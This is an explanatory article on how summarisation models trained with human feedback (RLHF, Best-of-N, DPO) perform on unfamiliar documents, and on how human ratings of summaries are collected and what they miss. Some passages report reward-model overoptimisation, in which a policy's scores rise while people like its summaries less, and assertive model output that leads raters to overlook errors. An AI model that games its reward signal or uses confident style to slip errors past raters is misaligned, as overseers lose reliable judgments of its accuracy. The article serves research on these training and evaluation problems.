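# How accurate summarisation models trained on human feedback are on unfamiliar text

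## How summarisation models learn from human ratings, and what counts as unfamiliar text

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a text, called the source document, while keeping its important information. Most such programs are now language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on examples of the work they want it to do.

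Training a model to reproduce summaries that people have written is called supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Stiennon and colleagues instead had people compare summaries, and trained the model towards the ones people chose. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had tried an earlier version, also at OpenAI, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers of chatbots later adopted it for general use.

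People choosing between two summaries weigh accuracy along with other qualities. In the OpenAI work, they compared summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit, but a user may want a summary of a court ruling or a clinical trial. Whether a model trained on these choices stays accurate on such documents depends on what it learns at each stage of training.

### One Reddit post through the pipeline

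Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues print one post in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips the day before his first ever date. He describes himself as "a bit scared" in the post but "terrified" in the TL;DR. Even this human-written summary exaggerates slightly, and supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples like it.

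In that stage the model receives the name of the forum, the title, the post and the label "TL;DR:", and training raises the probability it assigns to the author's own summary. The resulting 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary of the beach post included the date with a girl met a few days ago, the beach and the request for advice, but left out that this was a first date.

Next, paid labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The summaries came from the posts' authors, supervised models and earlier feedback-trained models. The project released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time.

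The comparisons train a reward model. It starts as a copy of the supervised model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Suppose a labeller prefers a summary that mentions the first date, and the reward model scores it 1.2 and the other summary 0.2. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model assigns a 73% probability to the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2.

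The formula has no term for the facts in the post, so accuracy affects the loss only through the labellers' choices. If labellers choose a lively summary with an invented detail over a dull correct one, training lowers the loss by raising the inaccurate summary's score relative to the correct one's.

The last stage trains the policy, the model that writes the summaries. It begins as the supervised model. For each post it generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward has a second term:

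R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised model the policy started from. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty because the average of its log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs.

The penalty can make training favour a summary with a lower score. For example, one possible summary of the beach post might score 1.5, but the policy is now e^14 (about 1.2 million) times as likely to write it as the supervised model was. The log ratio is 14, so the penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and the reward is 0.8. Another summary might score 1.0 with a log ratio of 2, so its penalty is 0.1 and its reward is 0.9. Ratios in the millions are possible because the probability of a whole summary is the product of dozens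 of token probabilities. The average log ratio for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from an older model, not how faithful a summary is to its source.

The finished policy's summary of the beach post mentioned the first ever date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips, and ended with "Thanks!". Both this summary and the supervised one are accurate, but the policy's has better coverage, meaning it contains a larger share of the important information.

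### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning. The supervised model generates N summaries of a document, and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the winner beats a fresh sample from the same model at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for four samples. This is because each of N+1 independent samples, ties aside, has the same chance of scoring highest. They also showed that log(N) − (N−1)/N, the formula Stiennon and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model, is only an upper bound. The method can only choose among the summaries the supervised model generates, so if all N summaries of an unfamiliar document contain an error, the winner does too. It also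 multiplies the computation needed at run time by N, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, considered impractical even for moderate N.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the separate reward model. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty has a known formula, which can be solved for r. The reward of a summary y of document x is then β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π is the policy and π_ref is the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the document and cancels when two summaries of it are compared. Substituting this expression into the reward-model loss gives a loss that trains the policy directly. With β at 0.1, if training has raised the log probability of the preferred summary by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5, the difference in reward is 1.0 and the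 loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO also has the policy summarise posts whose summaries no labeller has compared.

### The TL;DR and CNN/DM datasets

Stiennon and colleagues cut about three million Reddit posts to 123,169. They kept only posts of at most 512 tokens, from forums a general reader can follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. In later work, "the TL;DR dataset" usually refers to this filtered collection.

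The usual test of transfer is CNN/DM, a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles paired with the bullet-point highlights published beside them. OpenAI's team chose not to train on it because copying from the article does so well there. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article (a baseline called lead-3) an average of 6.23, against 5.54 for the highlights. Part of the gap comes from length, since lead-3 is about 50% longer. The researchers also examined 20 cases in which labellers had strongly preferred lead-3. In 13 of them, the highlights missed a key point, often because their writer assumed readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that is not in the article.

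The human reference summaries in CNN/DM are sometimes unfaithful to the article, so a later result that a model "matches the human reference" does not mean its summaries are faithful. ROUGE, the standard automatic score, counts the words a summary shares with the reference, so a summary can score higher for including a claim that is in the reference but not in the article.

### Unfamiliar documents, unfamiliar summaries, unfamiliar tasks

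"Out-of-distribution" is the technical term for unfamiliar text, and researchers apply it to several different changes.

In the simplest case of unfamiliar text, the task stays the same but the document differs in kind from those used to collect feedback. For example, a model trained on human ratings of summaries of dating posts might be asked to summarise a post about tax law.

Summaries can become unfamiliar to the reward model even when the documents do not. The reward model learns from summaries that earlier models wrote, and as training goes on, the policy starts to write summaries unlike any that labellers have compared. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting fresh comparisons during training. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output. The policy trained without fresh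 comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries. With enough training against a reward model, the policy's scores keep rising while people like its summaries less.

A test on familiar documents can also include unfamiliar summaries. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's pipeline with open code. They counted 47 distinct pairings of summary sources in the training comparisons, 241 in the Reddit validation set, and 7 in the CNN/DM news validation set. A reward model's accuracy on the Reddit validation set therefore partly reflects how well it judges unfamiliar summaries, so the gap between that accuracy and its accuracy on news does not isolate the effect of new documents.

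What makes a good summary depends on the task. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so labellers had to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as the post. Their instructions for news gave this less weight. The expected length also differs, and OpenAI's Reddit-trained policies wrote news summaries with about half as many tokens as the news-trained models did. These policies received no more than 512 tokens of any article, while the news-trained model from the same team received up to 1,999. A fact missing from a Reddit-trained policy's news summary may therefore have been missing from the text it received.

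Each of these is a change from the text used at a particular stage of training. The table lists that text for each stage in the 2020 work and shows how a CNN/DM article compares with it.

| Stage | Text used | A CNN/DM article is |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books and Wikipedia, 200 to 300 billion tokens in all | Probably familiar in kind |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reddit posts with their authors' summaries | Unfamiliar |
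| Reward model | Comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts | Unfamiliar |
| Reinforcement learning | Reddit posts without summaries | Unfamiliar |

A general web crawl almost certainly includes news, so good results on CNN/DM show that preferences learned on Reddit carry over to a kind of text already in the model's training data. They are weaker evidence about text that may not have appeared at any stage of training, such as a hospital's internal notes.

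### Faithful, accurate and true

A summary is faithful if it states only what the source supports and does not distort it. Accuracy is the degree to which its statements match the source, and labellers can rate it on a scale. Both are judged against the source, even when the source is wrong. Suppose a town newsletter reports that the local bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913. A faithful summary repeats the wrong date. Changing it to 1913 would make the summary unfaithful and hide the newsletter's error from the reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests models on claims they reject, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA.

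Researchers disagree about whether a summary is at fault when it adds true information that is not in the source text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued for allowing background knowledge if the result is factual. However, over 90% of the additions were wrong in the summaries they studied, which were one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by systems of that time. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put true additions in a separate category, "Out-Dependent". For example, one of their articles mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only a reader who knows golf can tell. About 9% of the sentences in their benchmark, averaged over models that included GPT-5, fell into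 this category. Benchmarks that treat such sentences differently will report different error rates for the same summaries.

Summaries can go wrong in several ways, and the differences matter when one compares error counts.

A **contradiction** is a summary sentence that the source implies is false. For example, an article in the benchmark of Ding and colleagues says that José Aldo is making the eighth defence of his title, against Conor McGregor, but the summary calls it McGregor's eighth defence.

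An **addition** is a sentence that the source neither supports nor rules out, and that outside knowledge does not support either. Another article reports that five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record, and that Camilo Villegas made two of them. The summary says that Villegas tied the record with his two. The article contains all of these details, but not the claim that his two tied the record. Maynez and colleagues call the misuse of a source's own material *intrinsic* hallucination, and material brought in from outside *extrinsic* hallucination.

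**Omission that changes the meaning.** Most omissions only reduce a summary's coverage, but some change the claim itself. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for summaries that drop a quantity, move a finding from the past tense to the present, or turn it into a recommendation. For example, "The drug reduced pain in 60% of the trial's patients" might become "The drug reduces pain". For summaries of conversations, *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists presenting what a speaker said as established fact among its errors. The bridge summary would contain the same error if the newsletter had only quoted a resident's guess.

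A strict check of each sentence should catch the missing 60%, since the broad claim does not follow from the narrow one. It will miss a summary that correctly reports the drug's benefit but omits that the researchers stopped the trial because of side effects. Each sentence follows from the source, but the summary still misleads the reader. Ding and colleagues' definitions apply to single sentences, so they do not cover this failure. Stiennon and colleagues' rating guide does, at least in principle, because it reserves the top accuracy score for summaries without "misleading implications".

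### How training has changed since 2020

The OpenAI pipeline trained one model for one task, with feedback data that anyone can download. General-purpose models now learn summarisation alongside other tasks, from a mixture of training signals. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained such models. Supervised fine-tuning used answers generated by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528. The reward model learned from 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two public sets of annotated comparisons, and the team's additions included pairs written entirely by models. To get a convincing bad answer, the team gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, then paired its reply with a weaker model's answer to the original prompt.

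After RLHF, the team ran further rounds of reinforcement learning on following instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. In these rounds, an automatic check can supply the reward, for example by comparing a result with the known answer or running the code. The team also dropped the KL penalty.

Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so the researchers used only prompts from that data. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better.

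The automatic checks in the training recipe can confirm the answer to an equation, but none of them checks a summary against its source. A summary's faithfulness still depends on the reward model and on whatever carries over from the other training.

The larger difficulty is knowing what counts as unfamiliar. NVIDIA published its training data, but DeepSeek did not disclose the technical details of its V3.1 model, as Wang and colleagues note. When a developer keeps the data private, outsiders cannot tell whether the feedback stage, or any other stage, included medical reports. Researchers can still test such a model on documents written after its training ended, on private documents, or on documents they invent. These documents are new to the model, but they may be of a familiar kind, such as news articles. Researchers can also compare a model's error rates across kinds of document. A difference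 would show where its summaries are less reliable, but unfamiliarity would be only one possible cause, along with length, technical density and the number of qualifications a faithful summary has to keep.

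## How human ratings of summaries are collected and what they measure

A reward model can learn to score accurate summaries higher only if labellers notice errors and rate summaries lower for them. The model that OpenAI trained on labels collected in 2019 mostly copied sentences, and the researchers redesigned the labelling for their 2020 study.

### The copying model of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues showed each labeller a Reddit post or a news article with four summaries and asked them to pick the best one. The short instructions described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that included information that was not in the text. The labelling company Scale AI supplied the labellers, who also saw about 100 comparisons that the researchers had judged.

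On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper gives two different figures for how often a labeller agreed with a researcher. The figure is 46% in the main text but 38% in an appendix table, which lists 46% as the rate of agreement between two labellers. Either way, labellers agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with each other, which suggests that the labellers were not applying the researchers' standard.

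After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It was selective about what it copied, opening with the post's first three words in 28% of all cases but in only 0.2% of posts that began with "hi", "okay" or a similar word. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. The researchers found this worrying and checked accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it.

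| Model | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news | How often labellers preferred the copying model to it (Reddit, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 96%, 91% |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 97%, 80% |
| Supervised, then feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 80%, 74% |
| Feedback only (the copying model) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – |

The models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. Adding feedback training to supervised training barely changed the accuracy count, and with 30 texts the difference could be chance.

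Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy but were not told to penalise copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying. But this does not explain why labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time. The researchers therefore suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary's sentences appeared in the text, which is much quicker than checking what they mean.

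In this experiment the most popular model was also the most accurate, so the ratings were a worse guide to the summaries' quality than to their truthfulness. If the second explanation is right, though, the labellers rewarded accuracy only indirectly, by matching sentences in the summary to the document. Someone can do that without understanding either text, and it doesn't help in judging a paraphrase.

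### How OpenAI collected comparisons in 2020

Because labelling and training ran side by side in 2019, the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's choices by the time Scale identified that person. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches and worked much more closely with the labellers:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labellers to do the same, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions.
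2. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw at once which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
3. Before seeing a post, the labeller read the summaries alone and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a person who already knew the story might not notice.
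4. The labeller then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, which ran from confidence that one was better to confidence that the other was.
5. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so that the team could measure agreement and show people where they differed. Most other comparisons went to a single labeller.
6. The researchers labelled some of the comparisons too, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers.

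The team paid labellers by the hour, so rushing through comparisons earned them nothing extra. Labelling the training set took thousands of hours.

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come from pairs of summaries by one small supervised model, the pairs that researchers had labelled most. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

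The 2020 comparisons were between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%, compared with 25% in 2019, and the rates for the two years are not directly comparable. A rough correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For two researchers, this gives (0.61 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.48 in 2019, using the exact figure from the appendix, and (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46 in 2020. For a labeller and a researcher, it gives 0.17 in 2019 (0.28 using the main text's figure) and 0.54 in 2020. The task was about as subjective as before, but the labellers had learned to judge summaries the way the researchers did.

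### What the scores measure

To evaluate finished models, labellers also scored single summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes.

| Axis | A score of 4 | A score of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Mistakes or confusing wording make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | At least one substantial claim is absent from the post or contradicts it | Nothing incorrect and nothing misleading |
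| Coverage | At least one important fact is missing | All the important facts are there |
| Overall quality | Acceptable, with a lot of room for improvement | Excellent |

A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, can score at most 5 for accuracy, but its overall score has no such limit. Stiennon and colleagues print ratings for summaries of a post by a woman with two jobs. She forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, and so got no shifts that week. The post's title, used as a summary ("Screwed up with boss... what should I do?"), received 7 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. A supervised model's summary received 5 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 3 overall. It scored higher overall than the error-free title even though it wrongly stated that she had been scheduled for the wrong week.

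The reward model was trained on the comparisons, not on these scores, and the instructions for comparisons were less strict about accuracy. They listed six qualities, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They said there were no hard rules for trading one against another.

### When the gist beats accuracy

One comparison in the 2020 paper illustrates the trade-off. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is very anxious about shopping for dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that she will cry in the shop and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming to help. She also describes trouble with her bridal party, as her best friend lives in another state and her sister feels entitled to be maid of honour.

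Summary A says that the bride is unsure whether to try on dresses and doubts that her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she thinks she will turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers judged A inaccurate, because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and B entirely accurate. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

A covers both of her worries, while B leaves out that she was shopping for a dress and that there was a wedding. A labeller could reasonably choose A as the better summary. The researchers' verdict on B is also open to dispute, since the post says that she worries about crying, not that she expects to. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair from ten on which labellers disagreed, so it shows that the trade-off exists but not how common it is.

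If all seven votes were in the training data, the reward model's loss on this pair would be lowest when the model gave A a 4/7 probability of winning. It would then score A, the inaccurate summary, higher than B by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With a single labeller per pair, as was usual, the data would record only a win for A or B, with no sign that the choice was close.

### Coverage and length

In the 2020 study, models with higher coverage scores tended to have higher overall scores. All of the models scored high on coherence, with little difference between them. The feedback-trained policies outscored the supervised models on every axis, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave the largest policy's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries.

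A longer summary has room for more facts. The feedback-trained policies learned to write near the TL;DR dataset's upper length limit. Stiennon and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how much of the preference came from length. In symbols, their model amounts to:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b + c · log(length of A / length of B))

Here a and b stand for the appeal of the two models' summaries at equal length, and c for the effect of length. Suppose a − b is 0.62, c is 1 and A's summaries are 25% longer than B's. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, so labellers should prefer A's summaries with probability σ(0.84), or 70%. For summaries of equal length, the logarithm is zero and the estimate is σ(0.62), or 65%.

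In the real data, this correction lowered the rate at which raters preferred the largest policy's summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The correction does not measure how much of the remaining advantage came from accuracy, since a summary can also fit in more facts by leaving out qualifications. The reward model acquired a bias towards longer summaries.

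### What agreement between raters can show

A high agreement rate rules out careless or random choices, but it does not show why people chose as they did. Two people can agree because they checked the same facts or because they liked the same confident tone. OpenAI also selected its labellers for agreeing with the researchers, which partly explains the 77% agreement rate.

The agreement rate also depends on which summaries are being compared. Two labellers agreed on 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on only 60% of pairs from the feedback-trained policy of the same size, with a standard error of six points on the second figure. If the drop is real, people's choices become less consistent as summaries improve and the remaining errors become harder to find. Using the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on one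 part of the training data. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement was not due to fixed differences in taste.

Newer studies of faithfulness also find substantial disagreement among annotators. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators rated claims in summaries of documents that combine text and tables. All three gave the same rating to between 69% and 75% of claims, depending on the quality they were judging. The highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on 19% to 25% of all claims, which is most of the claims they disagreed on.

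### Expert and crowd raters on the same summaries

The public benchmark SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of CNN/DM articles by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each summary from 1 to 5 under the same instructions. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared the two panels' average ratings. The correlation was 0.006 for consistency with the article, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. It was no higher than 0.072 for coherence, fluency and relevance.

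A single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their ratings differed between articles but hardly at all between the 16 systems. Differences between systems explained about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Both panels would have passed a check of agreement among their own members, even though the crowdworkers' ratings were useless for finding out which system wrote better summaries.

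Narayanan does not identify why the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings differed, or conclude that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.49 for the crowdworkers. The articles were ordinary news, so a lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' ratings. Because the two panels also followed different procedures, expertise may not be the reason their ratings differed.

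### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an overall score reflects factual errors. One group of crowdworkers gave model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides a score from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did "inconsistency" (misrepresenting the text in the request), the category closest to unfaithfulness.

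That analysis could count only the errors that the second group had found. In a further experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write cautiously or assertively, and checked 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Style | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers |
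|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported inconsistencies about a third as often as the researchers in normal prose, and about a seventh as often in assertive prose. The researchers' figures come from roughly 60 outputs per style, so the rise from 15.2% in normal prose to 19.3% in assertive prose is a difference of two or three outputs and may be noise. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Even so, the gap between the two groups is wide, especially in assertive prose.

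An overall impression can also affect how people judge specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included outputs written for a different request. The instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the request, but crowdworkers who rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant also reported more factual errors in them.

These habits could affect training. Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta chatbot trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

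Collecting more expert labels does not remove the problem. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined cases where language models disagreed with the human labels in summarisation benchmarks. The people who settled these disagreements sided with the models in most cases, even when the original label came from a majority vote among experts. They were especially likely to do so when a model had explained its reasoning and pointed to a passage. The evidence may have been good, but a detailed argument can persuade people in the same way as an assertive summary.

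Having raters check for specific errors before they give an overall score seems to help. When Hosking and colleagues did this, the scores followed the errors more closely. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked crowd raters for four separate scores and an overall ranking. On a five-point scale, human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness than summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models scored higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated models because asking only for an overall preference mixed fluency with content. In their own study, though, raters also ranked the human-written summary higher overall in 66% to 90% of pairings. Scoring faithfulness separately may have made the raters give it more weight in the ranking.

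### Judging a summary clause by clause

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary instead of picking the best summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both are real. Later researchers developed the idea by splitting summaries into small parts.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers that used datasets of long summaries, averaging at least 150 words. Of these papers, 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries, and most of the others asked raters to judge each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues compared that method with a finer one on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the finer method, three raters marked each clause as supported or unsupported by the source text, and the summary's score was the percentage of clauses marked as supported.

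Rating clauses instead of whole summaries reduced the standard deviation between raters' scores from 18.5 points to 6.8 on the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 on the biomedical articles. Averaging accounts for some of this drop, because random mistakes on separate clauses partly cancel out. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

The researchers also stopped the biomedical models from copying six or more consecutive words in half of their summaries. The spread for these summaries fell only from 11.7 to 9.3. As in 2019, people found copied text easier to judge than paraphrase.

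The clause score treats every clause as equally important, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date. A label for the whole summary does not identify which sentence is wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that such human labels are a poor guide to whether individual sentences are faithful. The study used language models to check sentences and tested them against a person who labelled 492 sentences without seeing the benchmarks' labels. The best model disagreed with that person on 10% to 14% of sentences.

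People can find about the same number of errors in summaries but disagree on where they are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the erroneous passages in a set of longer summaries, one marking 176 and the other 154. Their F1 score, which measures overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (identical marks), was 0.20, or 0.34 with more lenient matching. One person's marks may therefore give about the right number of errors but be unreliable as a list of corrections.

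Some sentences are too ambiguous to judge, and even careful raters would disagree if they had to call them "faithful" or "unfaithful". For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for such sentences in summaries of meetings, and two other experts reviewed their answers and made the final decisions. The labels had a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of about 0.73.

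### When the rater does not know the subject

A document can be unfamiliar to the person rating the summary as well as to the model. OpenAI limited this problem in 2020 by choosing text from general-interest forums. Its survey of 21 labellers covered their education but not their fields. The ratings it collected are therefore little evidence of how the same people would judge a summary of a clinical trial.

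Suppose a trial reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07, and the summary says that the drug cut the risk of death by 20%. A rater without statistical training finds "0.80" in the article and accepts the claim. A specialist reading the same sentence knows that an interval containing 1 is compatible with no benefit, and marks the summary as misleading.

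Ding and colleagues required annotators to cite evidence from the source for every "unfaithful" label, and found that locating this evidence took more time than any other part of the work. Krishna and colleagues tried automatically highlighting relevant passages in the stories, but raters caught deliberately inserted errors about as well without the highlights (93% accuracy) as with them (92%). Raters found the highlights less useful on the biomedical articles than on the stories, and nearly all of them said they needed to read the entire document. These raters had experience with biomedical papers, so the study does not show how people without it would have done. Thirteen of the papers in the survey state that judging long summaries requires experts, especially in technical fields.

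Judging coverage also requires knowing the subject, because the rater has to decide which facts are important. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared two automatically produced lists of a document's key facts, one made with a general method and one with criteria specific to the field. Two expert annotators preferred the field-specific list 90% of the time for medical literature and 62% for meetings. A lay rater may give a medical summary a high coverage score for including the wrong facts.

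Specialists notice things that a general rubric does not cover. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists read summaries written by a colleague and by three language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. They identified the colleague's summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%, compared with 25% by chance) and chose a model's summary in the rest. One specialist thought the colleague's summary was written to help readers interpret the data "as a clinician". The models wrongly described some of their summaries as systematic reviews, which the specialists considered an error no human writer would make. However, the task tested whether specialists could recognise a colleague's writing, which is a different skill from checking facts.

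None of these studies gave the same summaries to specialists and lay raters while varying only how familiar the document was. Familiarity could matter for training because it may affect how many errors raters notice. Suppose a rater always chooses an accurate summary over a better-written inaccurate one if they notice the error, but chooses the inaccurate one 60% of the time if they don't. A rater who notices a third of errors, roughly the rate Hosking and colleagues found for crowdworkers on normal prose, picks the accurate summary with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4, or 60%. A rater who notices only one error in seven picks it 49% of the time, so training would slightly favour the inaccurate summary.

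Adding more raters of the same kind widens the difference. If three people judge independently and the majority decides, the 60% rises to 65%, while the 49% falls to 48%.

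## Experiments in which people rated summaries of unfamiliar documents

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave their Reddit-trained models CNN/DM news articles and had people rate the summaries. The next year, several of the same researchers trained a model to summarise whole books, and people who had read the books rated its summaries. The models in both experiments are now several generations old, and researchers have since used human ratings to study somewhat different questions.

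### Reddit-trained models on news articles

The Reddit-trained models received the text of an article followed by "TL;DR:", the label that followed each post in their training. They had no training in summarising news. The articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work.

Labellers scored each summary from 1 to 7 on the same four axes as for Reddit. The researchers used scores because the Reddit-trained models wrote much shorter summaries than the news-trained ones, which made direct comparisons hard. The table also includes Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model, fine-tuned on CNN/DM. The last column of the table shows how much a model's overall score rose, on average, with each extra 100 characters.

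| Source of the summary | Mean overall score | Mean length in characters (standard deviation) | Points per extra 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, 1.3B | 4.11 | 141 (41) | 0.63 |
| Pretrained only, 6.7B | 4.60 | 142 (36) | 0.30 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 1.3B | 4.26 | 138 (34) | 0.68 |
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 4.41 | 127 (31) | 0.38 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 4.86 | 166 (30) | 1.28 |
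| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 5.25 | 175 (30) | 0.87 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 5.40 | 300 (103) | 0.37 |
| Published highlights (the references) | 5.54 | 314 (119) | 0.14 |
| T5, supervised on news, 11B | 5.92 | 316 (95) | 0.30 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 6.23 | 475 (114) | 0.34 |

The larger feedback-trained model scored 0.84 points higher than the supervised model it started from and only 0.15 points lower than a model of the same size trained on news. The smaller feedback-trained model also scored higher than the larger supervised model trained on Reddit.

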